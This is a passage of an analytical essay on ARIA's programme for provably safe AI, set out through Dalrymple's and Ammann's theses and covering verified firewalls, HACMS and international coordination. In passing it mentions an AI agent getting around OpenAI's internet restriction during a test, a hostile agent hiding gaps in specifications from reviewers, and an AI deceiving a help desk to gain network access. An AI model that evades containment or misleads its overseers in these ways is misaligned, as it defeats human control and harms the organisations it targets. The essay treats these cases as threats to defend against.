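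The case against is that a state that intended to race could have agreed to everything so far. It would lose nothing by installing an alert channel, endorsing guardrails that nobody has defined or promising to keep a human involved in military operations. Neither government has shown its intent through a larger sacrifice, such as closing data centres or admitting foreign inspectors. The labs gave up more by pausing, which makes their pauses more convincing, but a lab can end a pause whenever it likes. Nothing the two governments or the labs have agreed with one another is binding, open to checks by a rival, or tied to quantitative guarantees.

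Both cases are mostly about slowing AI down, and further progress could lead to a negotiated pause without making verified AI more likely. Proofs might become useful if governments adopted OpenAI's idea of thresholds, because someone would then have to decide what evidence a lab needs to cross one. A certificate could be part of that evidence for a controller with a narrow task, but nobody yet has a specification that a general-purpose model could be proved to meet.

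The roadmap's main dates for the labs' agreement have passed, though its final deadline of 2028 has not. No lab has announced a joint investment in the architecture, and no governments are known to be negotiating a consortium to build it. The organisers had expected a few dozen people in the companies to agree among themselves before states joined. In 2026 many of those people agreed that AI was moving too fast, but they did not think their agreement would be enough. Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company comply. In the United States, such a law would need the support of a president who has said he will not allow strong regulation.

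## What does the ARIA programme assume now?

By May 2026, before most of those events, ARIA had stopped counting on an international agreement. Dalrymple and then Ammann changed the programme in three steps, each for a different reason.

In November 2025, the reason for stopping the £18 million competition was the speed of AI progress, which had persuaded Dalrymple that AI companies would soon do much of the machine learning work that ARIA had meant to fund. He told ARIA, in an interview for its website, that the competition would probably have ended without a winner. When he said so to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, the technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not thought of stopping it, but he agreed, and so did the chief executive.

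The £18 million went to the programme's modelling and proof tools. Dalrymple had designed these mainly for AI that controls physical systems, but now also wanted them to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading test case became a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, which exposes them to attackers. He expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought, and work on information technology gives results faster than work on power stations. He did not mention international consensus in the interview, which ARIA introduced by saying that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged".

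Early in 2026, ARIA also cancelled its planned second round of projects on physical systems. The projects were meant to show companies a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's programme page, progress had since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This hypothesis was partly political, because a gatekeeper offers little protection if an attacker can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

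Ammann added the third reason in her May 2026 thesis, writing that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". She gives no evidence for this, though her judgement has held up so far. She refers readers to the November interview for a discussion of the changes, but Dalrymple does not bring up international consensus there.

### How the two theses differ

Ammann kept most of Dalrymple's mathematics. What she changed is mainly what has to happen outside the laboratory.

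| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Show that a gatekeeper works, and win a scientific consensus for it | Make proofs cheap enough for wide use, starting with cybersecurity |
| Main users | Experts and organisations that want to put an AI system in control of something | Fleets of AI agents that write code and proofs, directed by small human teams |
| Who must agree | The major players in AI | Nobody in advance, since each organisation decides what to install |
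| If others race | A player that stays on the safe path will probably lose | Not discussed, but verified systems would still protect their owners |
| Stakeholder bargaining | Helps to set acceptable risks, alongside stakeholder decisions on each release | Helps to choose specifications |
| End state | Defences strong enough to lift the limits on superhuman AI, in under 15 years | Verified systems spread after the programme ends, with no date for the end of the danger |

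Bargaining still has a role, but a smaller one. Ammann still wants formulas for combining people's preferences, including when those preferences are only partly known. But Dalrymple also wanted stakeholders to make go/no-go decisions about releases, and Ammann's thesis includes neither that power nor the institution whose releases they would have judged. The bargaining is now about what a particular product should guarantee, which could matter a great deal for software that decides which hospital patients to treat first. There is much less to negotiate for a firewall that protects a power station's controls, because almost nobody wants strangers to reach them.

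Ammann also hopes that working examples will change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe is achievable. Such a change would be a weaker version of the 2024 consensus, and the programme can succeed without it.

The programme now depends less on states cooperating and more on AI agents doing so. Ammann relies more heavily on AI than Dalrymple did, and lists as an open question whether leading models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". A proof checker offers some protection, but her AI agents would also help to write specifications and show human reviewers which parts to check, so a hostile agent could leave a gap in a specification and steer the reviewers away from it. Ammann was fairly optimistic about steerability in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay from early 2026 written with substantial help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. She wrote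 that if current methods of building AI remain dominant, existing techniques seem able to make powerful systems that are "essentially aligned". The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute were much less confident when they wrote to the prime minister in November.

### Why a firewall needs no treaty

The main political attraction of societal resilience is that it does not require international agreement. A grid operator can install a firewall without asking a foreign government, and the firewall will work whether or not that government joins a coalition.

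The argument begins with the speed at which AI now finds software flaws. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, published in May 2026, cites 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Another Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. However, Ammann explains in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that they must still install each repair on old machines that may have to keep running, and attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

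A repair closes one hole, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them. For a firewall, the specification might be:

For every sequence of messages *s* and every message *m* in *s*: if the firewall lets *m* through, the operator's rules permit *m*

If this holds, an attacker gains nothing by trying more sequences or by using a more intelligent AI to choose them. ARIA therefore argues that defenders have the natural advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks made only by sending data to a computer, and that attackers have been winning because of the way people write software.

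The operator also avoids the hardest part of the original plan, modelling the grid itself, because verifying the firewall requires a model of only the firewall and the computer it runs on. This is still difficult, because a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce a flaw that the source code did not have, and the processor may have flaws of its own. ARIA eventually wants proofs that extend down to the design of the chip, but for many processors the only description of their behaviour is hundreds of pages of ordinary, sometimes ambiguous prose.

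### What HACMS showed

Ammann's main evidence that this can work is HACMS, the DARPA programme on verified vehicle software, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, is now ARIA's chief executive. The vehicles included a small drone and a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. An important component was seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach). Professional hackers tried to take over the vehicles. In the best-known test, in 2015, they started with control of one part of the helicopter's computer and failed to break into the rest in the six weeks they were given.

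This was a demanding test, because a real attacker would first have had to get inside. But it was still red-teaming, which Dalrymple considered inadequate, and the hackers were people working without modern AI, so the rest of the confidence has to come from the proofs. HACMS also provides little evidence about how quickly a whole economy would adopt verified software, because it involved only a few vehicles, whose owners had wanted them rebuilt.

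The labour required was the main obstacle to wider use. The proof of seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because the work has tended to grow faster than the size of the software.

AI seems to be reducing this cost quickly. ARIA's call cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. Three specialists had previously spent five months on a similar task.

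In the benchmark, however, the models received a finished specification. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article on companies that verify software, that applications are much messier than mathematics, so somebody first has to define how each one should behave. Will Wilson, who runs the software company Antithesis, said his business had spent millions of dollars on formal verification, but its own tests then found more defects in the code. He has a commercial interest in testing. But June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, whose company Proofcraft specialises in verification, warn that developers who let AI automate the specifications may get a false sense of security.

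ARIA has tried to guard against this. Its teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and prove a component, one week for an independent red team to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose a harder target. The red team can watch the work throughout. Every team must publish its specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for gaps too.

By November 2026 ARIA was backing eight of these projects with £22 million, more than a third of the programme's budget. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Work was due to begin in September, so there would have been time for only one full cycle by November. ARIA still invites proposals on its funding page and reviews them every quarter.

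Companies are now investing in verification too, so there is a good case for asking whether ARIA's money is still needed. Inc. Russia reports that the start-ups &Truth and Harmonic have raised $70 million and $295 million respectively. ARIA can reply that companies will verify whatever customers pay for, which may not include an old gateway at a water plant, and that they have less reason than ARIA to publish their specifications. This reply is convincing as long as ARIA chooses targets that companies would neglect.

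### Which threats would remain?

ARIA's call attributes only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks to pure cyber. The rest involves methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with software before it reaches the customer. In one of the call's example projects, a team would verify the part of a private network that decides which devices may connect to which machines. The proof would show that only authorised devices get access and that they lose it when an administrator revokes it. But the team would assume that the organisation had given identities to the right devices. An AI that persuaded the help desk to register a laptop it controlled could therefore get access without invalidating the proof.

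If half of all organisations installed verified components that stopped every purely technical attack on them, and attackers otherwise carried on as before, the total cost of cyberattacks would fall by only 15–20%. The reduction might be smaller in practice, because attackers would turn to the other half or to deception. But if AI makes software flaws much easier to exploit, verification could prevent a larger share of attacks. ARIA also favours browsers, operating systems and other shared components, where one decision can protect thousands of organisations.

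The speed of adoption matters as much as coverage. Suppose that attempted attacks double every year while a tenth of all systems gain full protection each year. After five years half the systems are safe, but each of the others faces 32 times as many attempts as at the start, so the total number of attempts on unprotected systems is 16 times the original number (0.5 × 32). Not every attempt succeeds, so the damage would grow more slowly, but slow adoption could leave society worse off each year even if the technology works perfectly.

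Many of the catastrophes that worried Dalrymple are not mainly about software. A verified firewall does not stop a company from training a dangerous AI, or stop a biological virus that somebody has already released. The British government is paying separately for a £100 million laboratory to detect biological threats.

Two of ARIA's targets come closer to the original purpose. Verified software could make it harder to steal a powerful model from the company that trained it. It could also help contain AI agents during tests, like the one that got around OpenAI's restriction on internet access in September. Labs have their own reasons to want both. But a proof that an agent is contained covers only the escape routes it describes. For example, an agent could still write harmful code that an employee copies and runs elsewhere.

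Hardening also protects whoever adopts it, whatever their aims. If a state runs a secret AI project on verified machines, foreign intelligence agencies will find it harder to spy on the project, and a coalition might be unable to shut it down remotely in an emergency. The spread of secure computers could therefore make an agreement between rivals harder to monitor.

### Does resilience need a coalition after all?

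The 2026 programme can begin without a coalition, but its benefits depend on many people choosing to adopt verified systems. Suppose a water company would pay £10 million for a verified gateway and expects to save £6 million from it, while its customers and neighbours would save £8 million. The gateway would save £14 million in total, but the company would lose £4 million by installing it.

A government can solve this problem by paying part of the cost or making the gateway compulsory. It doesn't need its rivals' permission, so in this respect resilience is easier than the 2024 plan. Britain has begun to act on a similar idea. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the country's AI minister called for a "whole-society approach" to resilience, and that two government pilots had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities.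 That is still mostly the old method of finding and repairing flaws, and the report does not mention proofs.

The problem is harder across borders, because countries that contribute nothing still benefit from shared software and disease surveillance. Ammann recognises this in her essay, describing resilience as a set of public goods that markets undersupply and that "require coordination to build". She wants coalitions of humans and AI systems to pay for them. These would grow out of many separate agreements as AI made it easier to find partners, learn what they want, negotiate and check that everybody keeps their word. Her coalitions could start small and become more attractive as they grew, whereas Dalrymple's had to include the leading developers before it could work.

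She accepts that stronger members might gain more. If Alice has two units of wealth, Bob has one, and both double their wealth every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. This may satisfy Bob if he cares only about his standard of living. But the gap between them also doubles each year, which would worry him if they were rival states and wealth could buy weapons.

The approach depends on defence taking fewer resources than attack, which Ammann calls her best guess. If attack turns out to take fewer, she thinks there "may not be much anyone can do", so people should act as though defence can win. One reader of the essay suggested that states might instead use better verification to prove to one another that what they are building is purely defensive. Where attack takes so few resources that defence is impossible, states would need mutual restraint or a central authority. Scher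 and colleagues designed their treaty for much the same situation, so Ammann seems too pessimistic, although an agreement would be difficult to reach.

Resilience could also affect whether rivals want an agreement. In Dalrymple's model of the race, a country that can protect itself keeps more if it loses, which makes it less risky to trust a rival. But better defences also make an unrestricted race less dangerous. If they reduced the chance of a catastrophic accident from 50% to 30%, it would fall below the 34% needed to make a ten-year safe period worth accepting, and each side would do better to race whatever the other did. The world would be safer than in an undefended race but much less safe than under the agreement Dalrymple wanted. Settling for this is reasonable if the agreement was never going to happen, as Ammann seems to believe, but harder to justify if it was still possible.

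Ammann says her coalitions would fail against an actor with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to overcome everyone else combined. She thinks good defences would make such an advantage very hard to obtain, and she expects no single developer to dominate for at least a few more years. If one did pull far enough ahead, verified firewalls might slow it down, but stopping it would have required someone to restrain it earlier.
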